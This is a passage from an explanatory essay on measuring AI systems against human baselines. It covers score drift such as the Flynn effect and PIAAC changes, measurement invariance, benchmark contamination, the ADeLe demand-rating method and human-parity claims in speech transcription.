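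Luck also tends to inflate the top score more than other scores. Suppose that 100 people all have a true score of 50 on the vocabulary test, with an SEM of 4.5. The best of them will still score about 61 on average, and that lead will usually vanish on a second test. In real samples the top scorer is usually able as well as lucky, but the score still tends to overstate their ability. If the test is easy enough for several people to get full marks, the top score is limited by the number of questions.

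For most purposes, the 90th percentile is a better reference point than the maximum. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without steadily raising it, and one person's good day does not determine it. The maximum is useful for the narrower question of whether any human can do the task at all. A general sample is unlikely to include the best performers, so researchers answering that question should seek them out and test them repeatedly, as happens with chess champions.

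## Does the human reference point stay fixed?

A comparison with people can track machines over many years only if human abilities stay roughly the same. The OECD argues that these abilities are "relatively fixed over time", so a scale built on them should stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. It warns that benchmarks with no human baseline risk being overtaken quickly.

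FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. By September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as the outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too near the maximum for the test to separate them.

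The example also shows a limit to the OECD's argument. A stable reference point keeps a scale from shifting, but it doesn't raise the highest level the scale can measure. If a human scale for mathematics had ended at research-level problems, which very few people can solve, AI would have reached the top of it at about the same time.

### The Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who drew attention to it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, a meta-analysis covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries, put the average gain at 2.8 IQ points a decade. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) cites another meta-analysis that found a gain of 2.31 points a decade in the United States. The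 usual round figure is 3 points a decade.

The gains differed across abilities. The table converts the yearly rates from *One Century of Global IQ Gains* into SDs per decade, at 15 IQ points to the SD, and shows where a person who is average today would fall on norms collected ten years earlier.

| Type of test | IQ points per year | SDs per decade | Today's average person on ten-year-old norms |
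|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid (unfamiliar problems) | 0.41 | 0.27 | 61st percentile |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 0.20 | 58th percentile |
| Full scale (all parts together) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 57th percentile |
| Crystallised (acquired knowledge) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 56th percentile |

If these rates still held, old norms would overstate a machine's reasoning more than its vocabulary. But the rates are averages over a century, and the gains have slowed in recent decades. The gains are also uneven within each type of test. *To g or Not to g?*, an analysis of American children tested between 1957 and 1999, found no discernible pattern in how much different subtests had drifted. A researcher therefore can't update a whole set of old norms by subtracting one number.

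### The reversal in Norway

In several countries the trend has reversed. Some of the best evidence comes from Norway, where military conscription gave researchers test scores for the great majority of young men. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Each change was less than a fifth of an SD.

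Some researchers had blamed the decline on genes, on the theory that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) tested this in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* by comparing brothers. If the theory were right, average scores would fall because a growing share of conscripts came from low-scoring families, but younger brothers would have no worse genes than their older brothers. The analysis had to allow for birth order, because later-born children tend to score a little lower anyway, and for a growing number of men with no score, whose brothers tended to score badly.

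After these corrections, the trends within families matched the trends across them. Scores rose by about 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across families up to the 1975 cohort, then fell by 0.33 a year within families and 0.34 across them. Genes therefore explain little or none of the change. The cause must be something in the environment that changes over time and affects brothers differently, though the study could not identify it.

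It is less clear whether the men's underlying ability changed. The Norwegian Armed Forces have used the same test since 1954, with sections on figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise up to 1993 came mostly from figure matrices, and the later decline mostly from word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Neither trend reflected a change in the general factor behind all three sections. They conclude that the test's characteristics had changed, even though its questions stayed the same.

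This is a failure of *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test measures the same quality in the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean equal ability. A word that every recruit knew in 1954 may be rare now, and a recruit today with the same verbal ability could miss it. The same score can therefore reflect different levels of ability even when the questions haven't changed.

### Adult literacy and numeracy since 2012

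PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adults, is closer to what people do at work than an IQ test is. Twenty-seven countries and economies took part in both its first cycle, between 2011 and 2017, and its second, in 2023. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports these changes in their average scores:

| | Rose | No significant change | Fell | Largest rise | Largest fall |
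|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 | Finland, 15 points | Poland, 31 points |
| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 | Finland and Singapore, 17 points | Lithuania, 22 points |

Between the two PIAAC tests, literacy scores fell by 28 points in Lithuania and 23 in Korea, about half the width of a 50-point PIAAC level. Most countries' scores changed much less, but a shift that large in about a decade makes the human reference point hard to call fixed. The OECD gives no average change because the gap between the tests ranged from 6 to 11 years. It also urges caution about Poland, where many respondents gave unusual patterns of answers.

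Some of the change in scores could come from changes to the test. The second cycle used more digital texts, and everyone took it on a tablet, whereas about a quarter of respondents in the first cycle had worked on paper. The OECD linked the two cycles through questions that appeared in both, and widened its margins of error to allow for imperfect linking. The new format is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Finland's score rose by 15 points on the new test while Lithuania's fell by 28.

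The spread of scores also changed. In most countries, literacy scores fell among the weakest tenth of adults and rose among the top tenth, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). The gap between these groups widened in literacy in 17 of the 27 countries and economies, and in numeracy in 13. A machine whose reading ability stayed the same could therefore have outscored more of the weakest readers while falling further behind the best, and a comparison with the average would show neither change.

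### Drift compared with the choice of people

If IQ scores rise by about 3 points (0.2 SD) a decade, today's average person would score near the 58th percentile on ten-year-old norms. A machine that matches the average on those old norms would be at about the 42nd percentile of people today.

Changing the reference group shifts the human reference point much more than drift in the norms does. The 99th percentile is 2.33 SDs, or 35 IQ points, above the median, and drift of 3 points a decade would take more than a century to cover that distance. A developer who compares a system with the average adult and a critic who compares it with the top 1% will disagree by nearly twelve times as much as two researchers whose norms are a decade apart.

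The human reference point also differs between countries. Adults in Finland average 296 points in literacy, compared with an OECD average of 260, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. That 36-point gap is larger than any country's change between the two survey cycles, which were about a decade apart. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that "human level" often misleads because researchers draw their baselines from a narrow population. They propose calibrating test items against the whole world's population, on a logarithmic scale. With a base of 10, for example, one person in 10 would succeed at tasks on one level, one in 100 at the next level and one in 1,000 at the level after that.

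Drift still matters at the extremes and over long periods. If everyone gains 0.2 SD, the average hardly moves, but the share of people above the old 99th percentile rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The number of people who can outperform a machine at that level would then be about two-thirds higher than the old norms imply. Over three decades, gains at the same rate add up to 0.6 SD, which would put today's average person at the 73rd percentile of the original norms.

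### Renorming, practice and schooling

Publishers deal with drift by *renorming*, which means testing a new sample and setting its average to 100. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV) has norms from 2007 and 2008. For the fifth edition (WAIS-5), the publisher tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, mostly in 2023. If people improved between the two samples, a machine that performs equally well on both editions would get a lower IQ on the new one and could appear to have gotten worse.

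Winter and colleagues estimated the drift between the editions from 186 people who took both. They found 1.2 points a decade, well below the expected 3, and a separate comparison of 98 people aged 16 gave the same figure. The rate matters for diagnoses of intellectual disability, which can decide whether an American court may impose the death penalty. Guidelines call for psychologists to subtract 0.3 points from a score for every year since the norms were collected. For norms 16 years old, that is about 5 points, but at the newer rate it would be about 2.

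Winter and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that practice may have affected the results. People often do better on the second of two similar tests, so some participants took the older edition first and others took the newer one first. This design cancels out the practice effect only if the effect is equally large in both orders. Practice could also explain part of the Flynn effect, since experience with tests is one of its many proposed causes.

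Practice, or a change in who takes the test, might also explain a steep rise in test scores in Austria. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that the verbal arithmetic scores of Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers rose by 2.37 IQ points a year between 1992 and 2007. That is about 24 points a decade, three times the fastest national gains that Winter and colleagues mention. The sample was only about 170 people, and candidates for such jobs have good reason to prepare. Experts in one occupation may therefore be a less stable reference group than the general population.

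Schooling moves the reference point too. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different areas at different times. *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (Brinch and Galloway, 2011) used the reform to compare young men who had to stay at school with similar men who could leave. According to the summary of this study in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, each extra year of schooling added 3.7 IQ points on average, more than the Flynn effect typically adds in a decade.

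Later schooling seems to add less. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites a meta-analysis that put the gain at 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. The paper questions whether the last gain is real. We also can't assume that a better-educated population will always score higher. Educational attainment rose between the two PIAAC cycles, but the OECD found that this did not make up for the loss of skills.

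### With tools or without them

Tools change what people can do much faster than schooling does, and they can weaken the abilities they replace. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites researchers who attribute the decline in Norwegian scores partly to reliance on digital tools for calculation. If they are right, young Norwegians have become worse at arithmetic in tests but can still calculate as accurately as before when they have those tools.

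One reason to measure people unaided is that an ability is a lasting capacity of a person, and a calculator is not part of the person. Another is that a human reference point was supposed not to move with technology, but a baseline that includes tools moves as they improve.

Comparing an AI system with people becomes circular when those people can use the system. Suppose a system answers 80% of a set of legal questions correctly, lawyers working alone answer 70%, and lawyers who can consult the system answer 85%. If a new version reaches 90%, the lawyers who consult it will probably improve as well, and since they could always copy its answers, it may never overtake them. Comparing the system with lawyers who consult it measures what they add to it, which is useful to know but doesn't show how the system compares with people working without it.

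The argument for letting people use their usual tools is that they use them at work. An employer thinking of automating the accounts will compare the software with a bookkeeper who has a spreadsheet. Comparing it with a bookkeeper who has only a pencil would make the software look far more impressive than it should. It is also hard to say where "unaided" begins. Few people would object to glasses in a reading test, and written notes are a tool for memory. PIAAC added more digital texts because people now do much of their reading on screens.

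Unaided people are a better reference for a long-lasting scale because their performance changes more slowly than that of people using tools. A forecast about jobs also needs a baseline for people using tools, with the tools and the year stated, because a baseline from people with a 2021 search engine is already out of date for people with a 2026 AI assistant.

### What "fixed" can mean

The OECD's claim is sound if "relatively fixed" means slow compared with AI. Human averages usually drift up or down by a fraction of an SD in a decade, while AI systems exhausted FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months. But the drift differs between abilities and between countries. Levels on the OECD's own scales could also shift even if human abilities stayed the same, because the scales rank tasks partly by their difficulty for AI.

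Researchers can fix the reference point more firmly by dating it. If they record the questions, the people tested and the tools allowed, they can describe a machine as equal to, for example, the median adult tested without aids in 2023. Later changes in human ability cannot make that statement false, but it will gradually become less informative about the current workforce. To keep it useful, researchers need to test new samples every ten years or so, reuse enough questions to link the new results to the old ones, and check that those questions still measure the same ability.

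## When a test made for people is valid for a machine

Suppose a verbal test has 15 questions about the meaning of words and short passages, and five that ask how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of r's in "strawberry". A group of adults averages 15 correct answers out of 20, with 10 on meaning and all five on letters. A group of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also averages 15, but does so by answering all the meaning questions correctly and none of the letter questions.

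The adults and the models have the same total score but different abilities. An adult who got all 15 questions on meaning right would almost certainly get the letter questions right too, and score 20. The models do as well on meaning but score 15. The result also depends on how many letter questions the test's author happened to write. With ten questions of each kind and the same success rates, the adults would average 16.7 and the models 10. With 20 questions on meaning and none on letters, the adults would average 13.3 and the models 20.

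Real models have had this weakness. A language model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, rather than one letter at a time as a reader does. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, full marks for writing and none for recognising letters and decoding words. GPT-5 got full marks for both.

### Measurement invariance between people and machines

The verbal test lacks measurement invariance, the condition under which equal scores mean equal ability. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

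F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the quality the test should measure, y is a particular level of it, g is a group, and F is the distribution of the answers. The equation means that once we know a test-taker's level of the quality, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. This doesn't hold for the verbal test, because an adult and a model with the same command of meaning have very different chances of getting the letter questions right.

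Researchers usually check for invariance with a simple model of each question:

answer = α + λ × ability + error

The loading, λ, is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and α is the level the answer starts from. Researchers estimate both numbers separately in each group and compare them. If the loadings match but α is lower for machines, the question is harder for machines than for people of equal ability, and by the same amount for every machine. We can still compare machines with one another, but comparing them with people will underestimate them all. For the letter questions even the loadings differ, because understanding meaning better doesn't help the models count letters.

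Similar average scores for people and a model are weak evidence that a test works for both. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with personality questionnaires, on which people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the extraversion score. Suppose a language model answers 4 to everything. It scores 4 on each ordinary statement and 2 on each reversed one, so with equal numbers of each, its average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits. The model would look like a typical person, even though its answers didn't depend on the statements.

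### Threats to a fair comparison

A language model's training data may include the test, which AI researchers call *contamination*. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and can solve half of the others, it will score 65%, but only 50% on new questions of the same difficulty. Programmers could get a similar effect long before language models existed. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can see the tasks in human intelligence tests, work out the general solution themselves and write it into a program. The program's score then mostly reflects the programmer's reasoning. ANALOGY, which Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s, is an early example of such a program.

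Contamination can do more harm to a comparison with people than to a ranking of machines. Sühr and colleagues cite work by Recht and others, who rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested existing models on the new images. The models kept their ranking, but their accuracy changed a lot. Such a change undermines a claim that a model matches the average adult, because that claim depends on the accuracy itself.

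Multiple-choice questions can also contain shortcuts. Someone who knows half the answers on a test with four options per question, and guesses the rest, will score 62.5% on average. This barely distorts a comparison between people and models if both guess equally well. But a model may have learned from thousands of exam papers which kinds of option tend to be correct, and it could then beat chance on questions it cannot solve.

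Small changes in wording can also alter a machine's score. Sühr and colleagues cite studies in which models' accuracy fell when researchers changed the order of the answer options, and in which models did better when the correct answer was a common string of text. People are also sensitive to how a problem is worded, so some sensitivity is not a sign that a test is invalid for machines. But a change that hardly affects people may affect a model, or the reverse, so the measured gap between them can depend on the wording.

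Unequal instructions and time are easier to fix, but researchers have to notice them. A model may get several worked examples before the test, while people get one line of instructions. The closest equivalent of a time limit for a machine is a limit on the length of its output, since many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In an experiment on 15 language models, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, allowed most models 2,000 tokens and reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, 16,384. That was a sensible way to see each model at its best. If they had compared the models with people, they would also have had to decide which limit corresponds to an hour in an exam room.

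Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. Switching off search would prevent this, but they expect that to become harder, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They prefer to test the system as a whole, with its built-in tools, and to give the people in the comparison the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures search rather than memory, so they want researchers to decide how to handle tools separately for each test.

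### Performance and competence

Most of these threats inflate a machine's score. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in the journal PNAS in 2020 that comparisons can also be unfair to the machine. He borrowed the distinction between *competence*, what a system knows or can do, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion, from linguistics and developmental psychology. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Psychologists already allow for this difference when they test infants or animals, and Firestone wanted researchers to do the same for machines.

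Firestone's examples come mainly from vision. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, and an image classifier will then label a bus as an ostrich. Some of these alterations are too faint for the human eye to register, so they could not mislead people even if people processed images in the same way as the machine. The classifier's mistake is therefore not proof that it sees differently. Firestone suggested limiting machines as people are limited, limiting people as machines are limited, and sometimes giving each a different task suited to it. For example, a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "a bus with some noise on it", so a fair comparison might give people the same list.

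Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Zhou and colleagues included two old OpenAI models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, which often repeated the question instead of answering it, probably because OpenAI had not trained them to follow instructions. Their low scores therefore understate their ability by an unknown amount. Hu and Frank (2024) found that the choice of method matters most for small models, which do worse when asked to state a judgement than when researchers measure the probabilities they assign to each answer.

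A model that has memorised the answers performs well without the competence, and a model that repeats the question may have the competence without performing. This distinction between competence and performance also lets a model's admirers put any failure down to performance and its critics put any success down to memory. Anyone who offers either explanation should also make a prediction that can test it. If the format of the test caused a failure, the failure should disappear when researchers change the format but keep the same problem. If memory caused a success, the success should disappear on new questions of the same kind.

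### Do AI scores have the same structure as human scores?

If a test battery measures the same abilities in people and machines, a factor analysis of machines' scores should yield factors like the human ones. Several groups have run such analyses, and they disagree about how many factors there are.

An earlier Burnell paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 language models' scores on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests chosen to match broad abilities in CHC theory. All the tests correlated positively, as they do in people, and a strong general factor accounted for much of the correlation. Below it was one narrower factor that combined two abilities CHC separates, knowledge and reading/writing. Kipnis and colleagues (2024) found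 a single common factor across six benchmarks and over 5,000 models. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two components in a similar analysis.

The positive correlations are the one consistent finding. They may not reflect a machine version of *g*, because general improvement between generations of models can also produce them. Suppose two generations take a reading test and a mathematics test. The older models average 40% on both and the newer ones 80%, and within each generation the two scores are unrelated, with an SD of 5 points. If an analyst pools equal numbers from each generation, the correlation between reading and mathematics is 0.94, entirely because developers improved both skills between generations. Sühr and colleagues make the same point about size and training data, which raise scores on almost everything. The factors that analysts find in models may mostly reflect how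 much computing power went into training them.

The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, gives two reasons why the number of factors keeps changing. First, the population of models changes every few months. Factor analysis misses abilities that all models have or all lack, so the abilities it misses change too. The human population, by contrast, stays much the same from one study to the next. Second, the benchmarks are too few and too alike. Burnham's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics, so his analysis could hardly have found a factor for social understanding.

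These studies give reason not to assume that machine abilities are structured like human ones, though I don't think they show that machines have one ability, or three. Even finding the same number of factors in people and machines would not establish invariance, which also requires each question to have the same loading and the same starting level in both groups.

### The case against human tests, and the case for repairing them

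Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the arm has no pulse. They argue that test developers choose and score questions by studying the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. The trait a test measures may not carry over either. Psychologists define personality through differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a model.

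The best argument from Sühr and colleagues is that a test score may not predict the same things about a machine as about a person. Passing a bar exam helps predict how well someone will practise law because people who can pass it can usually do other things it doesn't test, such as checking that a case exists before citing it. A machine may be able to pass without having those other abilities. Sühr and colleagues mention a judge in Wyoming who sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. A high exam score is therefore poor evidence that a model can do legal work, even if the model didn't memorise any answers.

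They would prefer tests designed for AI, built around qualities in which models differ. But they admit that some basic questions are open. Nobody has settled whether a model counts as an individual or a population, since the same model can take on many different characters when it answers. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many derived from the same few originals.

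The objection applies most strongly to claims that a model *has* human intelligence or a human personality. It applies less strongly to the claim that a model answers as many reading questions correctly as the median adult, because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. With tests made only for AI, researchers also couldn't compare models with people, so they couldn't tell how many workers can outperform a machine. Human tests are therefore worth repairing, provided that researchers check separately whether the scores predict anything about the machine's work.

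Human performance is often poorly measured too. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that had measured it for comparison with AI models, and judged the methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm conclusions about whether people or models do better. Recurring faults included small samples of people who were easy to recruit, little attention to statistical uncertainty, and missing details about the participants and test conditions. For example, if ten people take a test and their scores have an SD of 15 points, the standard error of their average is 4.7 points, so a machine's five-point lead could easily be due to which people happened to take the test.

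Burnell and colleagues set out what a repaired test would need. Each task should isolate one ability. The questions should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should audit the questions and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty for people and include some that people find easy and machines find hard. The format should also vary, for example by mixing multiple choice with open answers, so that a quirk of one format cannot decide the result. People should take the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions, worked examples and tools.

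These rules address most threats to a fair comparison, but outsiders cannot inspect private questions and have to trust the auditor. The rules also don't guarantee invariance. In the verbal test, the models would be just as bad at counting letters with fresh questions and identical instructions, and only an item-by-item check would reveal that.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method in which raters judge how much of each ability a question requires, so its difficulty isn't set by human answers. The researchers then find the level of demand at which a machine begins to fail. Nature published the study in 2026, a year after the preprint.

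The method has 18 rating scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge: natural science, social science, formal science such as mathematics, applied science such as medicine, and everyday customs. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, which helps to separate memory from ability. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get only 60% of questions right if each question contains ten additions and all ten answers must be correct, although the arithmetic is no harder. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four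 options.

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+", and its rubric describes each level and gives three example questions for it. One of the paper's examples is a classic test of whether a child understands false beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. This question may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

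Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every ADeLe scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The spacing is logarithmic, as in Romero and colleagues' proposal. But Zhou and colleagues relied on education statistics and their own judgement and did not test people on the questions, so a model's level doesn't show what share of people it outperforms. They also want ratios to be meaningful, so that level 4 demands twice as much as level 2, but they have little evidence that it does.

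Applying 18 scales by hand to thousands of questions would be very expensive, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the authors rated 900 cases, with three people rating each, and met to resolve large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good. This agreement is more reassuring about the ratings' consistency than about whether they are right, since the human raters had also helped to write the method.

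To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers sort the questions by their level on that scale. They drop any question that has a higher level on another scale, so a question requiring level 2 knowledge and level 5 logic doesn't count as evidence about knowledge. They then plot the success rate against the level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model gets 94% of questions right at level 2, 83% at level 3, 59% at level 4 and 30% at level 5, its ability is about 4.3.

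Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 questions on which it averaged 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that including each level 5 question 500 times would have lowered the average to below 40% but left the success rate at each level and the ability score unchanged. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas factor analysis and the usual item response models need a whole population of test-takers.

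### How well the ratings predict success

A model's abilities can explain why it fails a question. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. To make systematic predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model called a random forest on the 19 numbers for each question, separately for each of the 15 language models. They compared this method with two alternatives that used the question's text: a smaller Llama model trained to predict success, and a random forest based on word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of word meanings.

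They scored the predictions with AUROC. If you pick at random one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
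|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Any question from the same task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Any question from the same benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than the trained Llama, though they took about four seconds of computing per model, compared with 300 hours for the Llama. They did better than the Llama on unfamiliar material, which is what matters when deciding whether to use a model for a new job. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far from certainty, and prediction accuracy fell most for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

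The authors blame this partly on a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, so the data showed little about where they begin to fail, and some of their estimated abilities lie beyond the top of the scale. Models have improved a lot since then. To extend the scales without changing the old ratings, Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10, for questions now rated 5+.

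Good predictions also don't prove that there are 18 separate abilities, since the researchers found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18. The scales are more useful for describing what a question requires. The ADeLe Team used them to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with the ones they measure by the team's criteria. The best match was 40%, for a set of science problems, and nine benchmarks got 0%, including question sets from the SAT and the LSAT, the American admissions tests for college and law school. The criteria are strict because a benchmark has to cover a range of levels on the abilities it is claimed to measure without requiring others. Few exams for people were written that way.

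Other researchers can reuse the ratings for new purposes, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) does to study what AI systems tend to do rather than what they can do. But a rating describes what a question would require of a competent solver, and a question may be hard for a machine for a reason no rater thought of. Counting the r's in "strawberry" would probably get a low rating on all 18 scales, since none of them covers spelling. The method would then wrongly predict success for a model that receives text only as tokens.

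## Language and reasoning: human levels and machine results

For more than a century, psychologists have measured how adults read and reason, so there is plenty of human data to compare machines with. By late 2026, the best AI systems outperformed the typical adult on most of the tests below. However, some of the human figures are less reliable than they appear, and in speech transcription, whether machines outperformed humans depended on which people they were compared with.

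### Reading and verbal comprehension

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Marc Brysbaert calculated these rates in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute.

Language models passed human reading speeds years ago. In *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023), the AI company Anthropic described giving its model Claude Instant all of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed so that the narrator worked on machine learning software. When asked what was different, the model found the line in 22 seconds. An average reader would need about three hours to read the novel, which has just under 50,000 words, so the model was roughly 500 times faster.

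But finding one absurd sentence is much easier than following a novel, and a reading rate means little if the reader doesn't understand the text. Hendrycks and colleagues scored reading comprehension separately, using a checklist of tasks worth three points. GPT-4 got two, partly because it could take in only a limited amount of text at once, which made long documents difficult. GPT-5 got all three in 2025. The checklist has no norm sample, so we can't tell from full marks what share of adults GPT-5 would outperform.

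The WAIS-IV, the Wechsler intelligence test for adults, has a norm sample of 2,200 Americans aged 16 to 90. Its verbal comprehension part covers word meanings, general knowledge and what pairs of words have in common. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave versions of this part to several leading models, which consistently scored at or above the 98th percentile, equivalent to an IQ of about 131.

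That result is believable, because a language model's training text contains most English words in thousands of contexts. Brysbaert and colleagues estimated in *How Many Words Do We Know?* (2016) that an average 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms such as plurals, and learns another 6,000 by the age of 60. But the warning from Sühr and colleagues applies here, since a large vocabulary is a sign of understanding in a person but may not be in a model.

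### Speech transcription and the choice of transcribers

Researchers measure transcription accuracy by the *word error rate*. They count the words a transcriber got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in a reference transcript. If the reference has 100 words and the transcriber gets three wrong, leaves out one and adds one, the word error rate is 5%.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's software had matched people at transcribing telephone conversations. The test used two sets of recordings, Switchboard and CallHome. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, which makes their conversations harder to follow. To measure human performance, Microsoft sent both sets through its usual commercial transcription process,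 in which one professional types out the recording and a second listens again and corrects the text.

A few months later IBM measured human performance again. It hired a transcription company, had three transcribers work on the recordings independently, added a quality check and used the best result. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon et al., 2017) describes the procedure.

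| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system made fewer errors than Microsoft's on both sets and would have beaten Microsoft's transcribers on both, yet IBM concluded that machines had not reached human parity. On CallHome, the error rates of the two groups of professional transcribers differed by 4.5 percentage points, while those of the two systems differed by 0.7. The verdict on parity therefore depended much more on who transcribed the recordings, and how carefully, than on which company had the better software.

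Both companies chose reasonable reference points. Microsoft measured what a customer would get from an ordinary transcription service, and IBM measured something closer to the best a careful professional can do. Neither measured the typical adult, who has probably never transcribed a telephone call and would presumably make more mistakes than either group of transcribers.

Developers have since moved to other recordings. In July 2025, the chip company NVIDIA released Canary-Qwen-2.5B, which debuted in first place on Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a widely used public ranking. The system's word error rate was 1.6% on the easier recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud, and 3.1% on the harder ones. In *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Amodei and colleagues had paid online workers to transcribe the same sets, two to a clip, and kept the better attempt at each. The workers'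 error rates were 5.8% and 12.7%.

On clear read speech, the machine made about a quarter as many errors as the online workers. Its error rate rose to 10.2% on AMI, a set of recorded meetings where people interrupt and talk over one another. That figure can't be compared directly with the telephone results because the recordings differ, but it suggests that casual conversation was still much harder for software to transcribe than read speech. To support a claim of human parity on meetings, a developer would need to pay good transcribers to transcribe the same recordings.

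### Logic puzzles that most people get wrong

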